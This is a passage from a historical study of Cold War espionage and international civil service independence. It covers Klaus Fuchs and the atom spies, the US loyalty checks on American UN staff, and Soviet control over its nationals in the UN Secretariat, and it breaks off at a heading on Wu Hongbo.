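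Fakley records that the British joined no groups working on the preparation, chemistry or metallurgy of plutonium, and the Quebec Agreement gave them no general right to information about the production plants. Fuchs therefore knew far more about how to use plutonium than about how to make it in quantity. But he had spent the first half of 1944 in New York, where he attended about eight meetings on the process design of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. His two jobs thus gave him information from two parts of the project that the Army had meant to keep separate. A decrypted Soviet cable of April 1945 also credits him with data on electromagnetic separation, a third part of the project outside his own field.

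The fence was a weak safeguard against him too. Fuchs had a second-hand car, and Richard Feynman, who knew him well at Los Alamos, told the FBI that Fuchs could easily have gone into Santa Fe whenever he wanted. Weisskopf thought that only a highly skilled scientist could have used what Fuchs might say aloud, but that a few pages of notes would have given Soviet scientists an intimate knowledge of the bomb. Guards could search for documents at the gate, but Fuchs could have written such notes from memory after leaving.

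### Americans and a Briton who also spied

After Fuchs's arrest, Senator John Bricker said the case confirmed his opposition to foreign scientists on atomic projects. The other known spies at Los Alamos do not support his argument, because they were Americans.

Theodore Hall, an American who had graduated from Harvard at 18, was working at Los Alamos in 1944 when, aged 19, he approached a Soviet representative in New York and offered to help. He gave the Soviets information about the implosion bomb independently of Fuchs. David Greenglass, an American soldier who worked as a machinist at the laboratory, supplied part of the bomb's triggering mechanism. Neither was a foreigner or a refugee, and the US Army had cleared both. Hall had been a communist and a labour organizer at college, and American investigators could have discovered this far more easily than the British could have traced Fuchs's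 student politics in Kiel.

Alan Nunn May, who worked in the project's Montreal laboratory, was born in Birmingham. He passed on a tiny sample of uranium-235 and data about a Canadian reactor. He was the first person convicted of giving atomic bomb secrets to the Soviet Union (*Alan Nunn May*, The Independent, 2003). He too held communist beliefs.

History News Network's *The spy who started the Cold War* identifies another foreign-born spy, Engelbert Broda, an Austrian in the British project, as a Soviet source whom MI5 followed for years and never caught. But three of these five people were natives of the countries that cleared them, and sympathy with communism or the Soviet Union links the five much better than birthplace does. A rule against foreigners would have stopped Fuchs and Broda, but it would also have excluded Frisch and Peierls, who started the British work, and the Soviets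 would still have had Hall's account of the implosion bomb.

Foreign birth did matter in a narrower way, because the evidence about Fuchs's early life was in Germany, where only Nazi officials could provide it. That was a good reason to investigate him harder in other ways, but after the war British security officers tended to treat foreign birth as suspicious in itself. Arnold believed that a foreign-born scientist's outlook depended partly on the hidden years spent in his country of origin. This attitude may have helped Arnold notice Fuchs, but it also encouraged MI5 to intercept Peierls's mail in 1947, which produced nothing, and to watch Peierls again after Fuchs's arrest.

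### How much time the Soviet Union saved

Estimates of how much time espionage saved the Soviet programme generally range from about a year to a few years. Gibbs estimates in the Cambridge thesis *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950* that all the atom spies together saved it "at least a year".

The figures vary partly because some cover Fuchs alone and others the whole group. Because Hall had also described the implosion bomb, the Soviets might have had the basic idea without Fuchs. However, two independent reports were worth more than one, since each made it less likely that the other was an American deception. Lavrenti Beria, the secret police chief who oversaw the programme, worried a good deal about being deceived. According to Cook's *Radioactive Leak*, he warned his scientists that they would all go "into the cellars" if the material proved false.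 The material saved them less time the more of it they felt obliged to check for themselves.

How much Fuchs's information helped also depends on what was holding the Soviet programme back. The Soviet Union had to find uranium, build reactors and extract plutonium before it could test a bomb. If that work set the pace, a finished design that arrived in 1945 would have gone unused for much of the time. But Weisskopf thought Fuchs could have helped most by telling the Soviets which lines of research to ignore, and the time saved by avoiding dead ends cannot be measured. The US government also published an official account of the project in August 1945, so some of what the spies supplied early would have become public anyway.

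Most historians would accept that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without spies, and that the spies helped it do so sooner. Giving a much more precise figure than Gibbs's for the time saved would require knowing how the Soviet programme would have gone without them.

### Venona and the confession

American codebreakers caught Fuchs, whom routine vetting had missed, through Venona, a project to decrypt wartime Soviet cables. Soviet clerks had reused cipher pages that were secure only if used once, which let the codebreakers read parts of many messages.

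One message dealt with an agent codenamed "Rest", who had handed over a document in June 1944. The document's serial number began with MSN-1, but the last digit was missing. Other details suggested that Rest was a British scientist with a married sister in the United States. In August 1949 the FBI asked the Atomic Energy Commission about the series and learned that it consisted of reports by the British group in New York. K. Fuchs had written MSN-12, a paper on the efficiency of a diffusion plant. The FBI then searched its files and found the German list and the sister, whose husband had belonged to the Communist Party.

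MI5 narrowed the British suspects down to Fuchs and Peierls before it settled on Fuchs. It opened his letters and tapped his telephone but found nothing incriminating. Neither Britain nor the United States was willing to reveal Venona in court, so MI5 needed a confession. When Fuchs's father accepted a post at Leipzig, in communist East Germany, MI5 had a pretext for sending William Skardon, a former policeman, to discuss the security implications with Fuchs. In December 1949 Skardon accused Fuchs of spying. Fuchs denied it, then confessed in January 1950. He pleaded guilty at a 90-minute trial on 1 March and received the maximum sentence of 14 years.

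According to the catalogue of the National Archives in London, Fuchs's conviction rested solely on his confession. He might well have stayed free if he had said nothing. The decrypts also identified Hall, who did not confess, and the United States never charged him.

The two allies had shared secrets on trust, but they had no agreed way of investigating a breach. The FBI wanted to question Fuchs about his American courier as soon as possible. British officials objected that no foreign agency had ever interrogated a British prisoner. When they relented, they at first wanted to keep the visit secret and exclude questions about atomic energy. FBI agents finally saw Fuchs on 20 May 1950, more than three months after his arrest. By then the FBI had found the courier, Gold, through its own inquiries, and Fuchs identified him from photographs. The FBI complained that the delay had seriously damaged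 its search.

In March 1950 the FBI also proposed that foreign governments submit a written report on each person they cleared, along with a questionnaire that the person had completed. This would have let the Americans see the evidence as well as the conclusion. Britain, anxious to reassure Washington, introduced positive vetting, a more intrusive inquiry into people doing atomic work.

### What was left of atomic cooperation

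Congress ended most Anglo-American atomic cooperation while Fuchs was still trusted, so his espionage was not the main cause. In 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed, in a memorandum the State Department later published, that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both sides agreed to stop. Roosevelt never told his own government about it. The Atomic Energy Act of August 1946, often called the McMahon Act, overrode the wartime agreements on the American side. It made communicating restricted data, civilian as well as military, a crime that could carry the death penalty.

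The espionage that influenced the Act was Nunn May's, not Fuchs's. Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, describes how news of a Soviet network in Canada broke in February 1946, while the bill was before Congress, and strengthened opponents of any international exchange. A section titled "Dissemination of Information" became "Control of Information". According to Piccolo (2023), in *Los Alamos and the British Mission*, the British scientists soon could not see even the reports they had written at Los Alamos. The last of them left in April 1947.

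Members of the British Mission took home what they remembered. This was not espionage, because the Americans had invited them to learn it. Britain began its own weapons programme in January 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. Fakley thinks the wartime collaboration helped the programme considerably.

By 1950 Britain and the United States had little atomic cooperation for Fuchs to damage. A limited arrangement of the late 1940s let Britain receive some technical information, and after the Soviet test of 1949 Britain was pressing for full collaboration, including on weapons. Brown judges that the exposure of Fuchs ended "any small prospect" of a joint programme. Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the talks went into a "deep freezer" and stayed there for the rest of his time in office. *What's the Context?* (2020), by the British government's historians, agrees that Fuchs's arrest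 suspended the talks between the United States, Britain and Canada, but says that it left the fundamentals of atomic cooperation unchanged.

Brown's account gives reasons to doubt that the talks would have gone far without the Fuchs case. The United States had already obtained the uranium it wanted from the earlier arrangement, and the Pentagon did not regard Britain as a safe place for atomic plants. Full exchange resumed only in 1958, after Congress amended the law. Fakley reports that when the two countries compared their weapons, they found that their separate programmes had produced remarkably similar technology.

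## The American loyalty investigations of United Nations staff

The United States had relied on Britain to vet Klaus Fuchs, but it set out to vet American UN staff itself. It was both their home state and the host state, since the UN had its headquarters in New York. Between 1949 and 1953, it gained much of the influence over appointments that the UN's founders had refused to give governments.

### Lie's arrangement with the State Department

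Early in his term as the UN's first Secretary-General, Trygve Lie asked Washington to help him find good American staff. Washington declined because it did not want to appear to influence his choices, as Lie recalled in a speech that Liberia's delegate quotes in the UN General Assembly's *421st Plenary Meeting* (1953). Lie had to hire fast and knew little about many of the people he hired. Most of the Americans whom investigators later pursued had come from US government jobs, and nobody in that government had warned him about them.

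The policy changed in the autumn of 1949. The State Department had become worried about communists among the Americans in the Secretariat, according to *The Acting Secretary of State (Matthews) to Certain Diplomatic and Consular Offices* (Matthews, 1953), a secret circular to 62 American posts abroad. The department made a secret arrangement with Lie to send him adverse comments on certain employees and candidates. Because the underlying information was classified, the comments were very brief, and Lie learned so little about Washington's reasons that he could hardly judge whether its objections were sound. He also believed he had no authority to dismiss people for being communists and had to find some other ground in the staff regulations.

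The State Department's historians found no document recording the arrangement, and later in 1953 department officials were still trying to find out how it had begun.

Consulting a government about its nationals did not in itself break the Charter. Even Yugoslavia's delegate, who was wary of American influence, told the Assembly that a Secretary-General could ask for information. But he thought that if a Secretary-General dismissed people merely because their government disapproved of them, there would be little difference between taking advice and taking the instructions that Article 100 forbids. The secrecy made this worse, because other member states could not tell whether Lie was taking advice or instructions.

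Secretary of State Dean Acheson described the practice in general terms in the State Department's *The Secretary of State to Senator Alexander Wiley* (1952). He pointed out that the United States sent the UN no classified information, so communists on the UN staff had no access to American secrets there. An American spy in the Secretariat could still have cultivated diplomats or carried messages, but would have found much less to steal than Fuchs did at Los Alamos.

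### The hearings of 1952

A federal grand jury in New York began investigating American communists in the Secretariat in the summer of 1952, and two congressional subcommittees held their own inquiries. The United States was then fighting communist forces in Korea under the UN flag, and Lie cited the 130,000 American casualties to explain the mood. The investigators asked American staff whether they had ever belonged to the Communist Party or taken part in espionage. Some refused to answer, invoking the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects people from having to testify against themselves.

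By February 1953 the grand jury had indicted nobody, but it had issued a statement criticizing both the UN and the State Department. Lie had resigned in November 1952 but stayed until his successor arrived. Urquhart's *Character Sketches* describes him as under attack from the Soviet Union as well as from Senator Joseph McCarthy and others. Abraham Feller, the UN's chief lawyer, killed himself the month Lie resigned.

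### The jurists' opinion and the dismissals

Lie suspended or put on leave the staff who had refused to answer, and asked three lawyers what he could do with them. The lawyers were William Mitchell, a former US Attorney General, Edwin Herbert, Britain's wartime director of censorship, and P. Veldekens, a Belgian professor. Of the sources used here, Widener's *U.N. Judgment Day*, a 1953 pamphlet that strongly supported the dismissals, gives the fullest account of their opinion.

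The lawyers argued that the United States had a special claim as host. Other governments could keep their nationals away from headquarters by refusing them passports, but Americans did not need passports to travel to New York. They concluded that the UN should not employ Americans whom it had reasonable grounds to believe were, had been or were likely to be engaged in espionage or subversion, and that it should dismiss active members of the American Communist Party. The lawyers also reasoned that people could properly invoke the Fifth Amendment only if they believed that a truthful answer would be evidence of a crime. In their view, an official who invoked it was therefore admitting grounds for suspicion, and the UN should dismiss him.

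This was a poor way to identify spies. Federal prosecutors were charging Communist Party leaders with conspiring to advocate the violent overthrow of the government, so even a member who had never spied had good reason not to discuss his membership under oath. The argument about the host state was stronger, but it would apply in any country with a UN office. Liberia's delegate told the Assembly that the Secretary-General needed a uniform policy for the nationals of every member.

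On 5 December 1952 Lie announced that he would base his personnel policy on the opinion, and he dismissed the staff who had refused to answer. According to the United Nations record of the Assembly's debate, one delegate accused him of dismissing about 200 people that year to remove opponents and frighten the rest. The delegate was plainly hostile to Lie, and the figure is not limited to loyalty cases. Widener counts 21 Americans who had invoked the Fifth Amendment and appealed against their dismissal.

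Matthews lists India, Canada, the Netherlands, Egypt, Belgium, Sweden, Mexico and France as having considerable reservations about the jurists' opinion. He expected most members to support it only if they became convinced that the UN would otherwise lose American support. He thought Congress would either withhold money or make it illegal for Americans to take UN jobs without clearance, and the Senate already had a bill that would have made doing so a crime.

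Lie partly retreated from the jurists' opinion before he left office. On 1 April 1953 he told the Assembly that he had rejected several of their recommendations, including special consideration for the host state. He also complained, fairly, that the member states had left him to deal with the problem alone. But he had acted on the opinion while it suited Washington, and he disowned parts of it only after the dismissals.

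### Executive Order 10422

President Harry Truman gave the checks a formal basis on 9 January 1953, shortly before he left office. In the original text, which the Truman Library's *Executive Order 10422* reproduces, the procedure had six main steps:

1. The Secretary-General gave the State Department the name of every American he employed or was considering.
2. The Civil Service Commission checked the files of the FBI, military intelligence, congressional committees and local police. It also consulted schools, former employers and referees.
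3. If the Commission found "derogatory" information, the FBI carried out a full field investigation. For internationally recruited staff, the FBI always did so.
4. If the FBI's report was also derogatory, the person could have a hearing before a regional loyalty board and appeal to a national one.
5. The board decided whether there was "a reasonable doubt as to the loyalty of the person involved" to the US government.
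6. The State Department sent the board's finding to the Secretary-General, with as much of the reasoning as security allowed, and he decided whether to employ the person.

The State Department could also pass on derogatory information before the hearing, so that the Secretary-General could consider suspending someone in the meantime.

As well as espionage and sabotage, the boards could consider "sympathetic association" with any group that the Attorney General had designated as communist, fascist or subversive, and an official could fail because of such an association.

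On paper, the Secretary-General had to meet a harder test than the boards. The jurists had told him to look for reasonable grounds to believe that a person was, had been or was likely to be engaged in espionage or subversion, while a board needed only a doubt about loyalty. Matthews hoped the information from Washington would usually persuade the Secretary-General anyway. He added that the difference in standards would help convince other member states that the United States was not trying to destroy the Secretary-General's independence.

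Like other home-state clearances, a loyalty board's approval did not protect the UN against an American who secretly reported on his colleagues to Washington.

President Dwight Eisenhower amended the order in June 1953 and gave the cases to a new International Organizations Employees Loyalty Board. As amended, *Executive Order 10422* (Office of the Federal Register, 1953) let people see a written statement of the allegations, bring a lawyer and cross-examine witnesses, but the board could still rely on confidential information that they never saw. By agreement, the programme also covered other international organizations, and came to apply to more than 3,000 Americans.

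### The FBI in the headquarters

Lie let American investigators do some of this work inside the UN building, although UN staff had promised to answer to no government. In *Le secrétariat des Nations Unies est…*, an article for the French newspaper *Combat*, Laugier (1953) criticized him for extending the American government's methods of inquiry to UN staff on the organization's own premises.

Dag Hammarskjöld became UN Secretary-General in April 1953 and later ended the FBI's use of the UN building. That left open what staff could tell agents elsewhere, and Hammarskjöld had heard that the FBI was approaching staff on matters unrelated to the loyalty programme. A draft letter in United Nations correspondence from May 1953 set out his views. Staff should generally cooperate, but they should not discuss unpublished UN business, their own or their colleagues' contacts with their home governments,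 or anyone's political or religious opinions. The last restriction did not cover possible crimes.

His advisers were nervous about sending the letter, and Constantin Stavropoulos, the head of the legal department, reported that they wanted to postpone it or cut it down. Only the ban on discussing UN business had an explicit basis in the staff regulations. The FBI might also have good reason to ask about an official's contacts with a foreign government if it suspected espionage, and the public might think the UN was obstructing a criminal investigation. The problem was difficult because the contacts that an independent secretariat should keep confidential from the host state are the same ones that would interest investigators looking for a spy.

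### The Tribunal and the International Court

The 21 dismissed Americans appealed to the Administrative Tribunal, the UN's court for employment disputes. On 1 September 1953 the Tribunal announced that eleven of them had won. According to Widener, the outcome depended largely on the type of contract, because the Secretary-General had wide discretion to end temporary appointments. The Tribunal ordered the UN to reinstate four people with full back pay and to give the other seven between $6,000 and $40,000 each. It also awarded $300 for legal costs in each case.

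Widener blamed Lie for losing the cases. He had given the dismissed staff severance pay, which the regulations forbade for anyone dismissed for serious misconduct, and this made it hard to argue that they had committed any. She may have been too quick to blame Lie's blunders, but his position was inconsistent. The judgments concerned the staff's contracts and did not establish whether any of them had been communists or spies.

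The four did not necessarily get their jobs back, because the Secretary-General could declare reinstatement inadvisable, leaving the Tribunal able to offer only money. Chile's delegate had complained about this in the General Assembly that April. It presumably helps explain why the bill rose from Widener's estimate of at least $135,000 to the $179,420 that Hammarskjöld asked the Assembly to provide.

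Many Americans were indignant at the idea of compensating people whom much of the US press called the "Red Eleven". The United States contributed 35.12% of the UN's regular budget, so it would bear over a third of the cost. The Assembly's budget committee had agreed to the request for funds, but opponents raised legal objections. In December 1953 the Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether it could refuse to pay.

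The Court answered on 13 July 1954, by nine votes to three, that the Assembly could not refuse on any grounds to honour the Tribunal's awards. Its reasoning, as summarized in the International Court of Justice's *Effects of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal* (1954), started from the Tribunal's statute, which made the Tribunal's judgments final and allowed it to overturn the Secretary-General's decisions. The Assembly would hardly have given that power to an advisory body, so the Tribunal was a genuine court and its judgments bound the parties. When the Secretary-General signed or ended a contract, he acted for the whole UN. The UN was therefore the losing party, and the Assembly, as one of its organs, had to honour the judgment.

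Opponents of payment had argued that the Charter did not authorize the Assembly to create such a court. The majority replied that the power was implicit, because the UN needed it to run an efficient Secretariat. They also held that the Assembly's control of the budget did not allow it to refuse to pay existing obligations. The League had refused to pay similar awards in 1946 while it was closing down, but the majority found the circumstances too different to follow its example. Judges Alvarez, Levi Carneiro and Hackworth, who was American, dissented.

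The opinion meant that a powerful member could not cancel a dismissed official's award by persuading the Assembly to withhold the money. But the Court noted that the Assembly could change the statute to allow reviews of future judgments. According to the case note *Effect of Awards of Compensation Made by the United Nations Administrative Tribunal*, the Assembly amended the statute as a consequence of the ruling.

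### How much spying there was

Supporters of the investigations had some reason to worry. Alger Hiss, a State Department official who had served as secretary-general of the San Francisco conference, went to prison for perjury after denying that he had passed documents to a Soviet agent. The strongest example from an international organization is Harry Dexter White, a senior US Treasury official who helped design the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and became its first American executive director in 1946.

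Elizabeth Bentley, a former courier for Soviet intelligence, told the FBI in 1945 that White had been a source. He denied it before a congressional committee in August 1948 and died a few days later. The Venona decrypts later supported the charge that he had passed on information, but historians still disagree about whether he thought he was helping a wartime ally or working for its spies.

White's appointment was controversial inside the government too. *Alleged Spy Dispute*, a press report of November 1953, quotes the FBI director J. Edgar Hoover as saying that neither the Attorney General nor the Treasury Secretary had liked the plan to send White to the IMF. According to Hoover, FBI agents could not follow White into the IMF building because it had extraterritorial status, and they had similar difficulties at the UN. Truman maintained that he had let the appointment go ahead to help catch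 White's associates, but Eisenhower's Attorney General disputed this.

White's case is weaker evidence about international staff than it seems, because as an executive director he represented the United States at the IMF and was not an international civil servant. The accusations against him mainly concerned his earlier work at the Treasury. A loyalty programme for international staff would not have helped much, because senior American officials already knew about the allegations and appointed him anyway.

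Frank Coe, another former Treasury official, did belong to the IMF's staff, as its Secretary. Bentley had named him as well. He refused to answer the Senate subcommittee's questions in December 1952 and lost his job. He later moved to China and worked for its government, which makes his political sympathies fairly clear. But the evidence that he spied is thinner than the evidence against White, and neither case shows that the Soviet Union obtained secrets from the IMF.

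The investigations produced even less evidence of espionage by Americans at the UN. The lack of indictments doesn't prove that nobody spied, since the United States never charged Theodore Hall, whom Venona had identified as a spy. But Lie dismissed people for refusing to answer questions, many of them about their politics, and not because he had evidence of spying. If any of them did spy, they probably had better opportunities in their previous jobs with the US government.

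The order also did not cover foreign nationals. Time's *Russian at the Back Door* reported that the United States had asked the UN to dismiss a senior Soviet staff member for attempted espionage. FBI investigations of his American colleagues, however thorough, could not have stopped him.

### The end of the clearance programme

The loyalty checks lasted for more than thirty years. Later amendments limited the check on applicants for short appointments to State Department files, unless those files contained derogatory information. The amendments also restricted the membership rule to people who knowingly supported a group's unlawful aims.

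David Ozonoff, a doctor who hoped to work for the World Health Organization (WHO), objected to being investigated again. In *Ozonoff v. Berzak* (1984), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit ruled that the order was too vague and broad, but limited its decision to WHO applicants. The court noted that the WHO had a loyalty agreement with the United States and apparently with no other country.

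William Hinton, an agricultural specialist who had written books about China, brought the case that went further. The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization had hired him as a consultant on grassland in Inner Mongolia in 1980, 1981 and 1982, and the American government had cleared him each time. In 1983 his clearance did not arrive. The organization told him it could not complete his appointment without the American report, so the supposedly advisory procedure was in practice a condition of employment. Hinton returned to the project as an employee of the Chinese government. He sued in 1984 and soon received his clearance, after a delay of about twenty months.

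In *Hinton v. Devine*, Troutman (1986) held that the whole order was unconstitutional. The judge found that it did not define "loyalty" or "derogatory information" and left investigators to decide what counted. He called its procedural protections "a sham" because the government could send damaging information to an employer before the person could answer it. He also criticized the government for investigating everyone, whatever their duties, without identifying any sensitive posts. The government had described Hinton to the court as an "author of political propaganda", which supported his complaint that it was judging him by his opinions.

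Parts of the ruling would make any vetting very difficult. Troutman found even the order's reference to espionage too vague because it was not limited to criminal convictions, but vetting is meant to find people no court has convicted. His objection to treating every post as sensitive was much stronger, since a grassland consultant in Inner Mongolia had little access to anything the United States needed to protect.

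The court's injunction stopped the programme. Mark Roy's note on the case, *U.S. Loyalty Program for Certain UN Employees Declared Unconstitutional*, reports that the injunction barred the government from advising any international organization about the loyalty of Hinton "or any other United States citizen".

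## Soviet and Chinese officials in the United Nations Secretariat

The Soviet Union itself chose its nationals for the Secretariat, took their salaries and supervised their work, whereas the United States tried to influence which Americans worked for the UN. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, doubted that an international official could be impartial.

### Khrushchev's challenge and Hammarskjöld's answer

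In 1960 the UN sent troops to the newly independent Congo, and the Soviet Union accused Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld of bias in running the operation. Khrushchev proposed replacing the Secretary-General with three people, one each for the Western, communist and neutral states. He later told the American columnist Walter Lippmann that there were neutral countries but "no neutral men". Lippmann concluded that the Soviet government now believed that no civil servant could be impartial.

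The San Francisco conference that drafted the Charter had already rejected a similar plan to choose deputies in the same way as the Secretary-General, because the deputies would have answered to the bodies that elected them.

Hammarskjöld replied to Khrushchev in his Oxford lecture of May 1961. He began with the League, whose officials could stay neutral fairly easily because they only prepared and carried out other people's decisions. The UN Charter gave the Secretary-General a more political job. Article 98 lets the General Assembly and the Security Council hand him political tasks, and Article 99 lets him bring threats to peace before the Council on his own initiative.

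Member states often gave the Secretary-General vague instructions because they could not agree on anything more precise. In July 1960 the Security Council authorized Dag Hammarskjöld to give the Congo military assistance in consultation with its government. That government then split into rival groups, each with supporters among the member states. Almost anything Hammarskjöld did would offend some of these states, but if he did nothing he would be ignoring a resolution that was still in force.

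Dag Hammarskjöld distinguished two meanings of neutrality. He argued that never taking a stand on a political question conflicted with the Charter, but that officials still had a duty, as they had under the League, to act without influence from national interests or ideologies. They could leave less to their own judgement by following the Charter, the law and earlier resolutions, and by consulting governments. He relied on their conscience for the rest. Officials could have sympathies and ideals, but, like judges, they had to make sure these did not influence their actions. Two weeks later, he told a press conference that there was "no neutral man" but there was "neutral action by the right kind of man".

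This is a good answer to Khrushchev's slogan, because having opinions does not mean acting on them at work. The comparison with judges is less convincing, because a judge usually has detailed law to apply and a higher court to correct mistakes, while Hammarskjöld had one paragraph of instructions on the Congo and a Council too divided to clarify it. He also thought an official who "knows himself to be free" from personal influences had done his duty, but a sincere official who was unaware of his own bias would pass that test.

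Khrushchev's proposal to replace the Secretary-General with three officials would not have made the office more neutral, because each of the three would have been partisan. If they had needed to agree, they would have reproduced the deadlock that had left the decisions to the Secretary-General.

Hammarskjöld's argument about job security was stronger than his appeal to conscience. In 1945 the Preparatory Commission had warned that officials could not be expected "fully to subordinate" their countries' interests if they were on temporary release from a government and depended on it for their future. By 1961 some governments wanted most of the staff to be seconded in this way. Hammarskjöld said that seconded officials did valuable work, but that the Secretariat would be seriously strained if they made up more than about a third of it.

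### How Moscow ran its officials

The Soviet Union seconded almost everyone it sent to the Secretariat. *Staff of the United Nations Secretariat* (1976), an article in an American law journal, found only one Soviet national with a permanent appointment. By contrast, 18 Americans were on secondment in December 1974, and nearly 500 held professional posts in the Secretariat in June 1975.

The fullest account of the Soviet system is the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Soviet Presence in the U.N. Secretariat* (1985), which American intelligence agencies wrote for the committee. According to the report, Soviet citizens did not apply to the UN; the Foreign Ministry collected nominations from other ministries, the KGB investigated the candidates, and the Communist Party's Central Committee approved them. The KGB and the GRU, Soviet military intelligence, also put forward their own officers,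 and the KGB invented careers for its people. The Secretary-General could choose only from people Moscow had already approved. This gave Moscow more control than it would have had under the consent rule that the Preparatory Commission had rejected.

The Secretariat seems to have accepted this. It did not seriously consider Eastern Europeans living abroad unless their governments had put them forward, according to the 1976 article.

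The system of salary kickbacks reportedly began after the Soviet ambassador to Austria complained in the early 1960s that young graduates in international organizations were earning three times his salary and buying Western cars. Moscow then required its UN staff to hand their whole salary to a finance clerk at the Soviet mission. The clerk gave them back what a diplomat of the same rank earned, plus 10 percent, and a housing allowance if they lived outside the Soviet compound. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence estimated that Moscow gained $20 million a year this way, or roughly $25,000 per person. Other member states paid about 90 percent of the salaries, so they were in effect subsidizing the Soviet mission.

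On paper, the UN paid these officials, as it pays anyone on secondment. In practice, the Soviet government decided what they lived on.

The Soviet mission also supervised the work of Soviet staff in the Secretariat. New arrivals reported to their superior at the mission before starting at the UN. Staff had to report every contact with foreigners, and many avoided meeting Western friends in the UN's coffee shops for fear of being seen and having to write a report. Each year they described their work and estimated how useful their post was to the Soviet operation. A KGB security officer monitored their loyalty.

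Tavadian argues that an international organization should act as a buffer between its staff and member states, so that officials owe their duties to the organization and governments have to go through it to reach them. The Soviet mission instead dealt directly with Secretariat officials.

Arkady Shevchenko was the most senior Soviet official at the UN from 1973 until he defected in 1978. The New York Times' *Spying at the U.N.* (1985) quotes his statement, in his memoir, that every Soviet national who took the UN's oath had to commit perjury. If so, the oath mainly penalized honest people, since a Soviet official who took it seriously could not have kept his job.

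Much of what the Senate report describes is officials steering UN affairs rather than spying. During a debate on the Congo in January 1962, the Soviet Under-Secretary-General passed five pencilled notes to the Soviet delegate. In 1978, Swiss schoolchildren holding a model General Assembly in the UN's Geneva building voted to remove the separate seats of Ukraine and Byelorussia, which were part of the Soviet Union. They found the doors locked the next morning because the Soviet head of conference services had shut them out without consulting the building's director.

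The intelligence work was more serious. UN staff could travel in the United States without the restrictions placed on Soviet diplomats, and their UN identification did not show their nationality. Soviets in the personnel office could search the files for signs of money troubles and character weaknesses in their colleagues that a recruiter could use. But Soviet staff also spent a good deal of effort copying technical literature from UN libraries, much of it presumably available elsewhere.

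### How reliable the American figures are

The Senate report says that 800 Soviets worked for the UN and that about a quarter of those in the Secretariat were intelligence officers. Its table lists 773, of whom only 469 worked for the UN itself. The rest worked for bodies such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (69) and UNESCO (59). According to the Los Angeles Times' *200 Soviets on U.N. Staff Are Spies, Report to Say* (1985), Senator William Roth announced before the report was published that 200 of the 800 were spies. If the one-quarter estimate covered only the 469 at the UN itself, the number would be nearer 120. An FBI estimate published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, put the share of KGB officers at about 30 percent.

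Each of these sources had a stake in the issue. The agencies that wrote the report were responsible for catching Soviet spies, and the report gives no evidence that outsiders could use to check its estimate of a quarter. Roth was sponsoring a bill to restrict the travel of Soviet UN staff. Shevchenko had broken with Moscow and was publishing a memoir. His agreement with the report is weaker support than it looks, because the report relies on an unnamed defector for at least one point, and that defector could have been Shevchenko.

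The report's description of the system deserves more trust than its count of spies. The description is detailed and includes things a propagandist would be unlikely to invent, such as the ambassador's jealousy over cars. The report is less fair when it contrasts Soviet officials with Westerners, whom it describes as normally working as true international civil servants. Western governments did not control their nationals in this way, but the United States was still putting Americans through loyalty checks in 1985. The report also acknowledges that Americans and Western Europeans had been overrepresented in the Secretariat from the start, which gave Moscow a reasonable complaint about staff numbers.

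Congress soon extended the travel limits on Soviet diplomats to Soviet UN staff. The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet Espionage at the United Nations* says that the State Department also ordered the Soviet mission to shrink from 275 people to 170 over two years. The UN held that travel limits on its staff would violate its 1947 agreement with the United States. The travel limits may have made spying on the United States harder, but they also restricted any Soviet official who was doing his job honestly, and they did not reduce the mission's control over him.

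### Yakimetz

Vladimir Yakimetz was one Soviet official who left this system. According to the United Nations (1987) summary of his case, he joined the Secretariat in 1977 on a five-year contract to revise Russian translations, and moved to programme planning in 1981. The UN then extended his contract to 26 December 1983, and his letter of appointment described him as on secondment from the Soviet government.

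On 8 February 1983 Yakimetz's superior told him that he intended to request another extension of Yakimetz's contract. The next day Yakimetz applied for asylum in the United States, and the day after that he resigned from his Soviet government posts. The Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, barred him from the headquarters building for the rest of his contract.

Yakimetz asked that autumn for an extension or, preferably, a career appointment. A recent General Assembly resolution entitled staff with five years of good service to "every reasonable consideration" for a career appointment. The UN refused. According to *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Schwebel* (Schwebel, 1987), the UN explained in a letter of 21 December that Yakimetz was not in the same position as most staff because his contract rested on a secondment, and that it would therefore not forward his name for a career post. In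 January 1984 the New York Times quoted one of Pérez de Cuéllar's senior aides as saying that an extension needed Soviet consent and that "the Soviets refused".

Yakimetz appealed to the Administrative Tribunal and lost in June 1984. The Tribunal held that changing a secondment required the agreement of the UN, the government and the official, so he had no right to expect an extension. The Secretary-General could have offered him a career appointment without Soviet consent but did not have to, and the Tribunal accepted the Secretary-General's assurance that he had given the matter reasonable consideration. It also cited a "widely held belief" that officials who broke their ties with their home country no longer met the conditions for UN employment.

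The International Court of Justice reviewed the judgment in May 1987. It found unanimously that the Tribunal had addressed, though not very clearly, whether the secondment was a legal obstacle to further employment. By eleven votes to three, it found that the Tribunal had made no error of law relating to the Charter. The majority said that its role was not to retry the case, but noted that the "widely held belief" was only the view of some delegates in 1953 and that the Assembly had never adopted it in a resolution.

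Schwebel, the American judge, thought the majority had avoided the real question. The December letter said that Yakimetz could not be considered for a permanent job because of his secondment, and Pérez de Cuéllar had produced no evidence that anyone had considered him anyway. Schwebel found it hard to believe that the UN was seriously considering him while barring him from the cafeteria. He also argued that an official who changed nationality to escape his government's instructions could be showing integrity.

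His reading of the letter is more natural than the majority's. But Pérez de Cuéllar had a practical reason to be cautious. If the UN had offered career posts to defectors, the Soviet Union might have sent fewer people or watched them even more closely, and he needed Soviet cooperation in his diplomacy.

The judges' votes are also a small test of Hammarskjöld's comparison. The American and Soviet judges took opposite sides, as Khrushchev might have predicted, but the Italian judge voted with the Soviet one, so the vote did not simply follow bloc lines.

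The case left the home state in control of the secondment, because extending it requires that state's consent. Legally, the Secretary-General alone decides whether a seconded official can start a new career at the UN. But he need not explain his decision in much detail, so a government's objection can determine the outcome without appearing in the stated reasons. Seconded officials who defy their governments therefore cannot count on the UN to keep employing them.

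In 1986, while Yakimetz's case was before the Court, the Secretary-General told an Assembly committee that an official's independence did not necessarily depend on a permanent post. According to a United Nations study of Article 100, he thought it depended on answering only to the organization and on protection from interference. Yakimetz, however, would have needed a permanent post as well as that protection to be independent.

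### Wu Hongbo

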